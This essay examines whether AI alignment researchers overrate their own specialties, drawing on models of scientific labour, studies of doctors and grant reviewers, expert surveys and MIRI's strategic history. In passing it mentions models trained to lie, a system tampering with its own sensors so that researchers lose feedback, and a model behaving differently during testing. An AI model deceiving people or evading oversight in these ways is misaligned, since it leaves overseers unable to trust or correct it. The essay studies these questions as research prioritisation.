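A large funder could correct a bad distribution. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who assigns scientists to theories, and the foundation Coefficient Giving is closer to that position than any funder in most sciences. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the foundation had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. If the foundation spreads its grants deliberately, researchers can be as partisan as they like. If it shares their enthusiasms, its grants will worsen the imbalance. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings.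 It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who attributes the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Hendrycks has his own views about what the field should do, but if he is right, grantmakers have been adding to researchers' partisanship instead of correcting for it.

Kitcher also assumes that anyone can recognise a correct answer when it arrives, as doctors eventually could when antibiotics cured ulcers. Some disputes in alignment can end in a similar way. For example, researchers can train a model to lie and test whether a probe catches the lie more reliably than questioning the model does. An advocate can lose a dispute like this, so committed advocates on both sides are probably useful. Researchers can only study stand-ins for the systems they worry about, so they have no such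 test for which specialty matters most, and stubborn people can keep that dispute going indefinitely.

Advocates can more easily stay committed to their own specialty if they don't read one another's work. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. In Zollman's simulations, groups did badly when they were both stubborn and had little contact with one another.

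Time may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the 100 researchers in the first example have so little time that each gets only a tenth as much done. The value of k drops from 0.05 to 0.005, and kN from 5 to 0.5, just below ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.51, so they should now all work on the better approach. (They don't lose much if they ignore this. An even split gives an 18% chance of success, against 20%.)

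Kitcher reaches a similar result for choosing between two theories, one of which is true. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the favourite and its rival, and p the chance that the true theory proves itself if enough people work on both. Working on the true theory from the start is worth u₁, working only on the false one costs as much, and settling the question later is worth a smaller amount u₂. The field should then divide its effort if

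p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

If the favourite has a 60% chance of being true and p is one half, dividing is better whenever a late answer is worth more than 40% of an early one. For someone who expects very capable AI within two years, a late answer may be worth almost nothing. If the favourite has an 80% chance and p is still one half, dividing is never better, because a late answer would have to be worth more than an early one.

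People who expect little time therefore have a reason to want agreement soon, but they also need to be right about which approach is most promising, and that is hard to judge in a field where researchers in every specialty put their own first.

### Working on an approach without believing in it

The models mostly require people to keep working on different approaches, and seldom require anyone to misjudge how good those approaches are. Kitcher's prize-seekers know that the second approach is worse, yet a third of them work on it. Kitcher notes that pursuing a theory one considers inferior would make little sense for a lone scientist who only wanted to believe the truth, but it can make sense in a community where enough people already work on the favourite.

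Zollman's scientists need stubborn beliefs only because he made them always use the method they think best. In a related model from 2016, Kummerfeld and Zollman had scientists try the other method some fixed fraction of the time, whatever they believed. When these scientists explored enough, free communication helped them, so they no longer needed isolation to protect them from early agreement. *The mix matters* likewise separates the rules for what to believe from the rules for what to investigate. An interpretability researcher could learn that an equally able colleague disagrees, lower their confidence that interpretability matters most to 50%, and still keep working on it.

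It is unclear whether people can work like this for ten years. Kaplan thought that science depends on scientists' belief in the worth of their work, and Kitcher counts perseverance and personal investment among the traits that may keep a neglected approach alive. Spending a decade on a problem is probably easier if you think it is the most important one in the world. But researchers can believe that their work is worth doing without believing that it matters more than everyone else's, and Altair seems to manage with only the weaker belief.

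Strong conviction also does more harm in some roles than in others. If an interpretability researcher oversells interpretability in a conference talk, evaluators and theorists can object. When the same researcher advises a funder, there may be nobody from another specialty present to object, and the funder may have asked for advice precisely because it can't judge the claims itself.

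## What measurements of specialists show

A funder who asks a specialist for advice needs to know how far to discount it for bias toward the specialist's own field. Nobody has measured this bias well in alignment researchers, but several studies have measured it in doctors and grant reviewers, who also have to judge their own fields against others. The results are mixed.

### Two treatments for one cancer

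Prostate cancer that hasn't spread is a useful test because two kinds of specialist treat it. Urologists remove the prostate, and radiation oncologists irradiate it. In 1998 Fowler and colleagues mailed a questionnaire to random samples of both groups in the United States, and reported the answers in *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists* (2000). They heard back from 504 urologists (64% of those asked) and 559 radiation oncologists (76%).

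One question was about men with an intermediate-grade tumour who could otherwise expect to live more than ten years. For these men, 93% of urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy were equally good. Both views can't be right, so most of at least one group was wrong. The urologists made the stronger claim, since most radiation oncologists claimed only a tie. Across most tumour grades and blood-test results, though, both groups were significantly more likely to recommend their own treatment than the other one.

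The doctors seem to have believed in the treatments they recommended. Relias Media's *Comparing Recommendations by Urologists and Radiation Oncologists* describes a 1988 survey that asked what they would choose if they had the disease themselves. In that survey, 79% of urologists chose surgery and 92% of radiation oncologists chose radiotherapy. A surgeon who recommended surgery only for the fee would presumably not choose it for himself or herself.

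Urologists and radiation oncologists didn't favour their own treatment on every question. Both groups gave patients similar estimates of the risk of complications, and urologists recommended radiation more often than surgery for sufficiently advanced tumours. They disagreed mainly about which treatment does more good, the question on which they had the least evidence. AHRQ's *Urologists and Radiation Oncologists Agree on Some Aspects of Prostate Cancer Treatment* (2000), a press release from the government agency that paid for the survey, notes that randomized trials hadn't yet shown that either treatment improved outcomes, or that either was ineffective.

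The survey can't show why each group preferred its own treatment. Students who think surgery works best may become surgeons. A urologist sees how surgical patients do over the years but sees less of the patients who chose radiation. Income and pride could also contribute.

Comparing the two groups also can't reveal a bias they share. The alternative to both treatments was watchful waiting, in which the doctor monitors the cancer and treats it only if it gets worse. Only 10–20% of either group favoured this even for the mildest tumours. Yet the only randomized trial comparing surgery with watchful waiting had found no difference in survival over as long as 23 years, according to an editorial by Timothy Wilt cited by Relias Media. One of Fowler's colleagues, Michael Barry, advised patients to see a specialist of each kind before deciding. That is good advice for choosing between surgery and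 radiation, but both doctors will probably tell the patient that he needs treatment. A funder who consults an interpretability researcher and an evaluator has the same problem if both overrate technical research compared with, say, slowing AI development.

The pattern has lasted. In a later survey, which its organisers mailed to 1,366 American specialists and reported in *Specialty bias in treatment recommendations and quality of life*, urologists were again more likely to recommend surgery at every level of risk. Doctors' preferences may affect what happens to patients as well. Medical Xpress (2010) reports a study of men on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, in which the pattern of specialist visits and treatments suggested that they do. (The men didn't see specialists at random, though. A family doctor may send a patient to a surgeon because he is fit enough for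 an operation.)

### Reviewers who know the field and like it

Danielle Li used applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists decide which medical research gets money, to separate what specialists know from what they like. A survey of opinions can't do this. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

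The figures below come from *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), an earlier draft that covers almost 100,000 applications. It quotes a reviewer on how the bias feels to someone who has it. In the reviewer's account, someone who works on neurotoxicology and thinks it is what's really interesting in the field will conclude that people who don't work on it aren't doing interesting science.

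Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers cite good scientists more often, so applicants with close reviewers should win more grants even without favouritism. To control for this, Li used the difference between a committee's permanent members, who serve for four years and do most of the initial assessments, and its temporary members, who have less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. These applicants should be about equally good, but their close reviewers differ in influence.

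Li also needed to know how good the applications were, including the rejected ones. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, and tend to publish it whether or not they win. So she counted citations to the papers they published on the same topic within a year of the decision, which was too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

In simplified form, she then estimated

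chance of funding = a + b × (close permanent reviewers) + c × quality + d × (quality, if a permanent reviewer is close).

The quantity b measures favouritism as the extra chance an applicant gets regardless of the application's quality, and d measures better information as how much more strongly the committee responds to quality when a permanent member knows the area.

Li found both. Each additional close permanent reviewer raised an applicant's chance by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Favouritism accounted for 0.5 points of this, as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality. Before Li controlled for anything, the gap was 3.3 points. Attributing that whole gap to favouritism would have overestimated its effect more than sixfold.

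Reviewers' knowledge of their own area had a proportionally larger effect than their bias. An extra 100 citations raised an application's chance by 0.67 percentage points if no permanent reviewer was close, and by 1.09 points if one was. When Li simulated committees that treated close applicants like any others, about 2,500 of the 93,558 decisions changed, and the funded research had 2–3% fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in the published version at around 3%. By this measure, a funder who banned specialists from judging their own area would do slightly worse than one who tolerated their bias.

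Funding decisions followed citations more closely when a reviewer's own work was close to the applicant's. Li uses this to answer the objection that what she calls favouritism might be reviewers recognising good work that other people undervalue. If it were, she argues, decisions should have followed citations less closely in those cases.

The net benefit is small on average, and in the worst quarter to a third of committees, better applications were less likely to win. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that in financial regulation the harm from bias may well outweigh the benefit of expertise. She also says that researchers who expect a funder to be biased against their field may put less effort into their work. If students expect alignment funders to prefer interpretability, some may never take up theory, and the loss would not show up in any analysis of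 the applications that funders receive.

Each NIH committee also covers a single theme, such as cellular signalling. Li therefore measured favouritism between neighbouring areas, where a reviewer's knowledge of nearby work is most useful. The equivalent in alignment would be an interpretability researcher choosing between interpretability proposals. A researcher dividing money between interpretability and evaluations would have the same bias but less of the knowledge that made up for it in Li's study.

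### Specialists who mark their own area down

In an experiment, reviewers gave their lowest scores to the proposals closest to their own work, which suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever is close to what they do.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, used a real grant competition at an American medical school for research ideas on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some from the field and some from outside it, and gave each one 15 of the 150 proposals at random. The reviewers worked alone and scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities. Because reviewers from inside and outside the field got proposals of the same quality on average, Boudreau and colleagues could compare their scores without measuring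 quality.

A librarian hired for the study labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The study measured the distance between a proposal and a reviewer by comparing these keywords with those on the reviewer's own papers, then ranked all 2,130 pairs from closest to furthest. After adjusting for the quality of each proposal and the generosity of each reviewer, scores were about 0.9 points higher for the furthest pair than for the closest, or about half a standard deviation of the adjusted scores. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had.

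Rivalry probably doesn't explain why reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Competitors should be most threatening when they are very close, but scores rose steadily with distance, without a sudden drop for the nearest proposals. Close proposals that were also highly original didn't do especially badly either. Seniority made no detectable difference, and the pattern held for nearly everyone. The average reviewer's slope was 1.48 points with a standard deviation of 0.61, so if slopes follow a bell curve, about 99% of reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own. Distant reviewers probably weren't just guessing, since that should have made their scores more scattered, and the scores showed no such difference.

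Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more about a proposal than other people do, and that most of what the others miss is bad. This seems plausible. Anyone can see why it would be useful to detect deception with a probe, but it takes an interpretability researcher to notice that the proposed experiment lacks a crucial control. The study can't show whether the reviewers closest to the topic were right or too harsh, because nobody observed the proposals' true quality. The choice of reviewers did matter, since using only the closest reviewers' scores moved the average proposal by about 32 places out of 150.

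This result counts against the view that specialists rationalize, since the simple version of that view predicts the opposite. But the reviewers were scoring individual projects, not judging whether hormone research deserved more money than heart research. Someone can think that most interpretability papers are poor and still think that interpretability matters most. They may even want more money for the field because the papers are poor. Fowler and colleagues asked doctors about a whole method of treatment, which is closer to asking alignment researchers about a specialty, and the doctors strongly preferred their own.

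The conflict with Li's result is harder to explain, since her reviewers also scored projects. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss the applications in committee. Li also defined closeness by whom a reviewer had cited, so her reviewers may have favoured people whose work they used rather than a topic. If so, hiding names might remove much of the favouritism while keeping the reviewers' expertise, though nobody has shown this.

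A funder who sends every proposal to the nearest specialists and then ranks all the proposals on one scale may be unfair to areas with plenty of specialists. Suppose one of two equally good proposals goes to reviewers at the 10th percentile of distance and the other to reviewers at the 90th. The second will score about 0.7 points higher, by the estimate of 0.9 points. A small specialty such as agent foundations, for which close reviewers are hard to find, might therefore benefit. An unusual approach could lose whatever it gained, though, because Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined keywords in ways rarely or never seen before.

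Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 experiments on peer review and concludes that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Peer review is also more reliable at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work. If alignment is similar, a funder should take seriously an interpretability researcher's judgment that an interpretability project is hopeless, but give much less weight to the same researcher's judgment that a good interpretability project is better than a good evaluations project.

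### Forecasting one's own catastrophe

People who study a danger might overrate it, which would make their own field look more important. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chance of disasters caused by AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other things. Some were experts on these risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events.

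According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For catastrophes caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.1%. The experts' median for catastrophe from any cause was about twice the superforecasters', while the AI experts' median for AI catastrophe was nearly six times the superforecasters'.

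The gap on AI could be larger because AI experts overrate the danger they study, because superforecasters underrate a danger that has no track record, or because people who already feared AI went to work on it. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that this kind of selection should make experts systematically optimistic about their own research. AI experts and superforecasters differ in many ways besides their specialty, so we can't attribute the whole gap to experts' loyalty to their field.

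The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and rewarded people for being persuasive, but the groups' views hardly converged. Participants have blamed tiredness (they had been forecasting for months before the two groups met), loyalty to their teams, and opposite biases in the two groups. Several months of argument didn't show which side was biased, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

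### What 53 AI experts said

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked research areas within AI safety and security. They divided the work into 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with first authors on well-known papers in each area. Fifty-three researchers rated at least one area.

Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated areas within them on two five-point scales. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

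Work on predicting which new abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Six of the top ten areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, which fits the view of evaluators who think tests should come before other work. Theoretical areas ranked near the bottom, but they covered the theory of machine learning, such as why training finds the solutions it does, rather than agent foundations. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the question about tractability also disadvantages any project that needs more than two years.

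Many of these scores come from few people. The average area got about five ratings, and O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three on either scale. Tests of whether models can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ranked second, with a promise score of 20.22 based on three people's ratings. Their average for importance was 4.67, so two of them answered 5 and one answered 4. If one of those who answered 5 had answered 3, the average would have been 4.00 and the promise score 17.33, and the area would have ranked fourteenth.

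O'Brien and colleagues were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. This is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents made 546 assessments in total, or about ten each. If someone thinks that only three areas in ten are both important and tractable, the chance that a random ten include at least one of them is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Respondents also assessed areas in which they had expertise, rather than random ones.

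The more serious problem is that people were mostly rating their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues say that because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own areas. They had asked people to stick to what they knew partly in the hope of making any such bias uniform. If every specialist adds the same amount to their own area's score, the order hardly changes. If some add more than others, it can reverse, as in this invented example:

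| Area | Impartial score | Score if everyone adds 0.4 | Score if evaluators add 0.8 and the others 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Interpretability | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Evaluations | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

Evaluations research moves from last place to first, although nobody's work has changed. There is little reason to expect specialists to overrate their own areas by equal amounts. In the selection model, honest newcomers overrated their specialty by more when their first impressions were noisier, and some specialties are much harder to judge from outside than others. The scale also stops at 5, so an area that deserves 4.8 can gain only 0.2, while one that deserves 4.0 can gain a full point and catch up. In the survey, two areas averaged 5.00 for importance.

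Some of the results are evidence against the idea that everybody promotes their own work. The people who gave machine-learning theory low ratings had chosen a category that included it. People who rated access control, which limits who can use a model and how, gave it 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so they thought the problem was very important but doubted that $10 million would do much about it. A specialist seeking a modest grant would be unlikely to say that, but one seeking a large grant might, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend programmes of more than $10 million for security.

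### A survey that would measure the bias

A better survey would have everyone rate every specialty and say which one they trained in. Rating 105 areas twice each would take too long, but five or six broad specialties would be manageable. The organisers could then compare interpretability researchers' scores for interpretability with everyone else's.

They would also have to allow for some groups being more generous than others. Suppose the averages came out like this:

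| Who is rating | Interpretability | Evaluations | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Evaluators | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Interpretability researchers score their own field 0.5 points higher than evaluators do, and evaluators score theirs 0.8 points higher than interpretability researchers do. Evaluators look like the more partial group. But they also score theory 0.3 points higher, and neither group works on theory, so they may just be generous. Taking 0.3 off all their scores leaves interpretability researchers favouring their own field by 0.8 points and evaluators favouring theirs by 0.5. (This assumes that neither group has a special reason to like or dislike theory.)

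The survey would need more people than O'Brien and colleagues had. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, it would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap between insiders and outsiders at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Such a survey would show how much each specialty favours itself, but not why, since people may choose a specialty because they already think it matters most. A training programme could rule out this explanation by randomly assigning twenty trainees who are equally suited to interpretability or evaluations. It could ask them to rate the importance of both fields before they start and a year later. Any preference for their own field that developed over that year would have to come from what they had learned or come to want.

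AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, used part of this design in 2024, but for causes instead of alignment specialties. It asked about 250 people active in effective altruism, who worked on more than ten different causes, how promising they found each cause. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare above AI risk. Researchers who run a larger survey of the same community objected that in their data, people working directly on these causes put AI risk and biosecurity first. The two surveys sampled different people and asked different questions. People who rate how promising each option is can score them all highly, so an alignment survey should instead ask them to divide a fixed budget between specialties.

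AE Studio also asked its respondents to predict how the rest of the community would answer, and they greatly overestimated its enthusiasm for causes concerned with the long-term future. Alignment researchers may be just as wrong about one another. An evaluations researcher who assumes that most interpretability researchers privately agree that evaluations matter most has no reason to reconsider, but might do so if a survey showed that they disagree. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers as well, but nobody appears to have published a comparison, from that survey or any later one, of how each specialty's members and everyone else rate that specialty.

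## Theorists and empirical researchers on each other's motives

Some theorists say that empirical researchers, who train and test models, work on easy problems because they can't face the hard ones. Some critics say that the theorists call alignment hopeless because their own approach made no progress.

### Looking where the light is

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the theorist John Wentworth retells the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers similarly choose problems they can make progress on over problems that might decide whether humanity survives.

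He thinks selection explains most of this. Alice and Bob, two new computer science graduates, each get a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check. Bob works on debate, in which models argue with each other to help a human judge. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can see his results but can hardly measure whether his work makes anyone safer.

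Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 70% of the first group and 20% of the second leave. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problem and 51 on the easy one, so the easy problem's share of researchers has risen from 50% to 95%. This would happen however important the easy problem was, because importance isn't part of the calculation. Wentworth himself says that under this model the easy problems may be the right ones. The model explains how a field could crowd around the wrong problem, but it isn't evidence that alignment researchers have done so.

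Selection can also work on ideas. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race and needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing. Another has views that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The company adopts a version of the second adviser's views that supports racing even more. That adviser may be sincere, but the company's optimism is still poor evidence that optimism is justified.

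Wentworth's other explanation is closer to motivated reasoning. Carol, who is also working on latent knowledge, notices that a system could tamper with its own sensors, so that nobody would see anything wrong and researchers would lose the feedback they rely on. She wonders whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. She finds reasons for this afterwards. She may assume the difficulty away, say that she is making useful marginal progress, or say that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the harder problem. If someone talks her out of one reason, she will find another. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never questions her choice at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

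He mostly blames recruitment. Many researchers arrive through effective altruism clubs at universities, and he thinks the typical science student lacks the background to start working on the hard problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc, because physicists who grasp these problems tend to see ways to start on them at once. He doesn't require the credential (he has only an undergraduate degree), but he doubts that a doctorate in machine learning gives comparable general skill. He would also like the recruits to form a mostly separate community. In Zollman's simulations, scientists who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree on the better method, which gives some reason to worry about that separation.

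### Choosing a problem because it is solvable

A critic who later reviewed the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation. If someone has a 1% chance of solving a problem worth 100 points and a 50% chance of solving one worth 5, the easier problem is the better choice because its expected value is 2.5 points rather than 1. But if solving the easier problem does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, it is worth 0 points whatever the odds. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the easier problem is worth 5 points or 0, and the answer doesn't depend on Carol's state of mind.

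Researchers told that their work won't solve alignment often answer that it may be part of a larger solution. This could be an excuse, but a lot of science has progressed through partial contributions. One researcher who largely shares Wentworth's diagnosis thinks that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the hard problems by working outwards from the easy ones, but far too slowly. For that researcher, the case against streetlighting depends partly on how much time is left.

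The reviewer also thought that most of the post read like a complaint, from someone who likes physics-style approaches, that the average alignment researcher has different taste. Wentworth does end up recommending more people who find his kind of problem approachable, which looks like suspicious convergence. He would recommend the same thing if he were right. But physicists may see footholds in these problems because theorists have posed them in terms that suit physicists, in which case the physicists would be standing under a streetlight too. (Wentworth doesn't think that only theorists can make progress on the hard problems.)

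A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful but questioned whether researchers need to confront the central problem. The reviewer thought people with good enough research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity.

Commenters also disagree about whether researchers avoid problems because they are hard. One doubted it, because people in the field gain respect by finding new difficulties, and thought about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the problem as a whole. Another insisted that it happens, and recalled people saying openly, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. These are all impressions of people the commenters knew, and researchers tend to know others who share their views.

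### The accusation in reverse

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* is the transcript of an online conversation from September 2021. In it, Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that most alignment work seemed to him fake, pointless or predictable. In the comments, a researcher called adamShimi accused leading theorists of following puzzles that fascinated them and dismissing everyone else's work. According to adamShimi, when these theorists realised they weren't making progress, they declared that everyone else was still wrong instead of trying something different.

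adamShimi later apologised for the comment's tone and framing, calling it needlessly aggressive and uncharitable. One participant who also doubted the importance of agent foundations replied that this wasn't enough to show that Yudkowsky's pessimism was a way of saving face. Researchers often spend years on work that turns out not to matter much, and what they do once that becomes apparent is more informative. The same participant thought that everyone's views looked suspiciously flattering to their own efforts, including the views of people who expect alignment to be easy. If it turned out to be hard, those people's skills and contacts in the AI industry would be worth less.

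adamShimi agreed, but thought the point applied more to MIRI, because researchers who work with machine learning had changed their minds several times while MIRI had done so only under tremendous pressure. adamShimi added that knowing more about MIRI's internal debates might change this view.

The accusation was partly an attempt to explain a view that Yudkowsky didn't hold. adamShimi had understood him to mean that other people's work had no value and that they were only pretending to care about alignment. After a long exchange with a MIRI employee, adamShimi concluded that Yudkowsky meant only that the work, though it might be interesting, didn't bring a solution significantly closer.

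Another participant suggested that the two sides were having different debates, one about how hard alignment is and the other about how well current techniques work. The participant compared Yudkowsky to someone worried about ageing who keeps meeting people with promising cancer treatments, which might work very well without stopping anyone from ageing. adamShimi wasn't persuaded, and thought people disagreed more about the techniques.

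The people who understand a problem best may also be the most pessimistic about it. One commenter compared alignment to building a bridge to the moon. Someone who develops stronger metals can build a taller tower and feel they are making progress, but no metal will be strong enough because the moon moves relative to the earth. Another compared the theorists to a person who has concluded, from studying nutrition and their own genes, that exercise will never give them muscle, when they could still go to the gym for a month and see.

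The gym and tower comparisons each assume an answer to the question in dispute. A month at the gym is a quick test with a clear result, while a month spent on the tower produces encouraging results that mean nothing. Which comparison fits depends on whether we can learn much about far more capable models from success with today's.

### The case for each kind of work

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments for MIRI's kind of theory that people on both sides had been mixing up.

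| Argument | What the theory would do | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Help with some safety problems | The research may do more harm than good if it also makes AI more capable |
| Deconfusion | Make people less confused about minds and agency | Other research does this too, and imprecise ideas may not be enough |
| Precise specification | Let people build at least one safe system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to apply |
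| Prediction | Let people predict roughly what any advanced system will do | The same, with a more demanding goal |

Incidental utility is the easiest argument to defend, but it doesn't imply that theory matters more than other research. The other three arguments do, because they imply that nobody can align a system smarter than humans without theory. Supporters of deconfusion compare the current situation to planning a moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. A theorist who retreats to incidental utility when challenged, and later returns to saying that theory matters most, has changed the claim.

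The objections to precise theories come from people who work on AI safety. Rohin Shah doubts that MIRI's theories will ever be exact enough to build further theories on. Daniel Dewey, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the closest existing examples, idealised mathematical models of reasoning, don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Rice and Manheim also report that Wei Dai, who has defended decision theory research as useful for safety, stopped doing it partly because it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone looking only for reasons to continue would be unlikely to think of that concern.

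RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, makes a related case for formal work. Its founders, who come from cryptography and other fields, want to define safety properties in advance and design systems that provably have them. They argue that testing is crucial for finding failures but can't establish that important kinds of failure are absent. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time (because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the calculation doesn't hold if the model behaves differently during testing.

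The cryptographers are recommending their own field's methods, but the arithmetic would be the same if an evaluator had done it. A better objection than one about their motives is that a proof covers only systems that satisfy its assumptions, and a company may build one that doesn't. RESI describes its work as a complement to evaluations and interpretability, not a replacement.

The best argument for empirical work starts from the possibility that neither a complete theory nor a long pause will arrive in time. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) considers what to do if governments fail to agree on a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously might be a few months ahead of the rest, and could use that time for alignment research with help from AI systems on the brink of superintelligence. They would need good alignment teams to do this well. Alexander calls this plan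 dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a pause. The plan resembles one of Carol's excuses, that near-term AI will solve the harder problem, so someone can give that reason after thinking about it at length.

### How MIRI left technical research

MIRI's history is relevant to adamShimi's charge that theorists change course only under pressure. MIRI says in its 2024 mission and strategy update that its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on building communities interested in existential risk and rationality from about 2006, and on agent foundations from 2013. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new, engineering-heavy alignment projects.

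In December 2020 Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That push was heavy on engineering, so the accusation that theorists despaired when pure theory stalled isn't quite right. But MIRI also says that nobody, including MIRI itself, has made much progress relative to what is needed.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The update gives two reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. The public and policymakers had also responded to warnings about extinction better than the leaders had expected. The leaders still thought policy work was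 very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked worse.

One MIRI staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies were needed more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. An outside reader of MIRI's update wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do work that might need quite different skills.

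MIRI has since gone further in the same direction. Its fundraising appeal at the end of 2025 described technical research as its main focus until about 2022. In 2025, according to MIRI (2025), its efforts centred on a book by Soares and Yudkowsky about superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily news service about AI and reported on an op-ed calling for the United States to lead a global halt, a sample treaty, and six new papers by its technical governance team. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with plans to show a video in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. If the criticism is fair, this is a mistake one might expect from people who had spent twenty years writing for technical audiences.

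### A specialty dropped and a belief kept

MIRI gave up the theoretical work its staff had trained for, which counts against the idea that its researchers hold their views only to justify the years they spent on theory. Yudkowsky has noted that he sharply changed MIRI's public mission twice without losing his job, and that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind.

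MIRI kept its belief that alignment is extremely hard, and if anything strengthened it. According to its 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky don't think humanity should attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and would rather enhance human intelligence first. MIRI's failure to solve the problem isn't embarrassing if nobody could have solved it. Someone protecting their reputation might also stop research and start warning the public, so MIRI's decision to do so doesn't rule out the face-saving explanation.

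Failure is also evidence that a problem is hard, though one failure is weak evidence. Suppose I think there is a 50% chance that people can solve alignment in the time available, and that if they can, a good team has a 30% chance of doing it. If the team fails, I should lower my 50% to 41%, since (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41. Three independent failures would lower it to about 26%. If the three teams shared the same assumptions and were bound to succeed or fail together, their failures would lower it only to 41%.

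A commenter on MIRI's update worried that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and had mistaken their limits for the limits of the problem. The commenter thought only 10 to 20 people had tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had similar backgrounds. Late nineteenth-century physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and the problem looked intractable until somebody dropped that assumption. The commenter's explanation doesn't assume that MIRI wanted to save face, and is closer to Veblen's trained incapacity. MIRI also has reasons for pessimism besides its own failures, such as the speed of AI progress.

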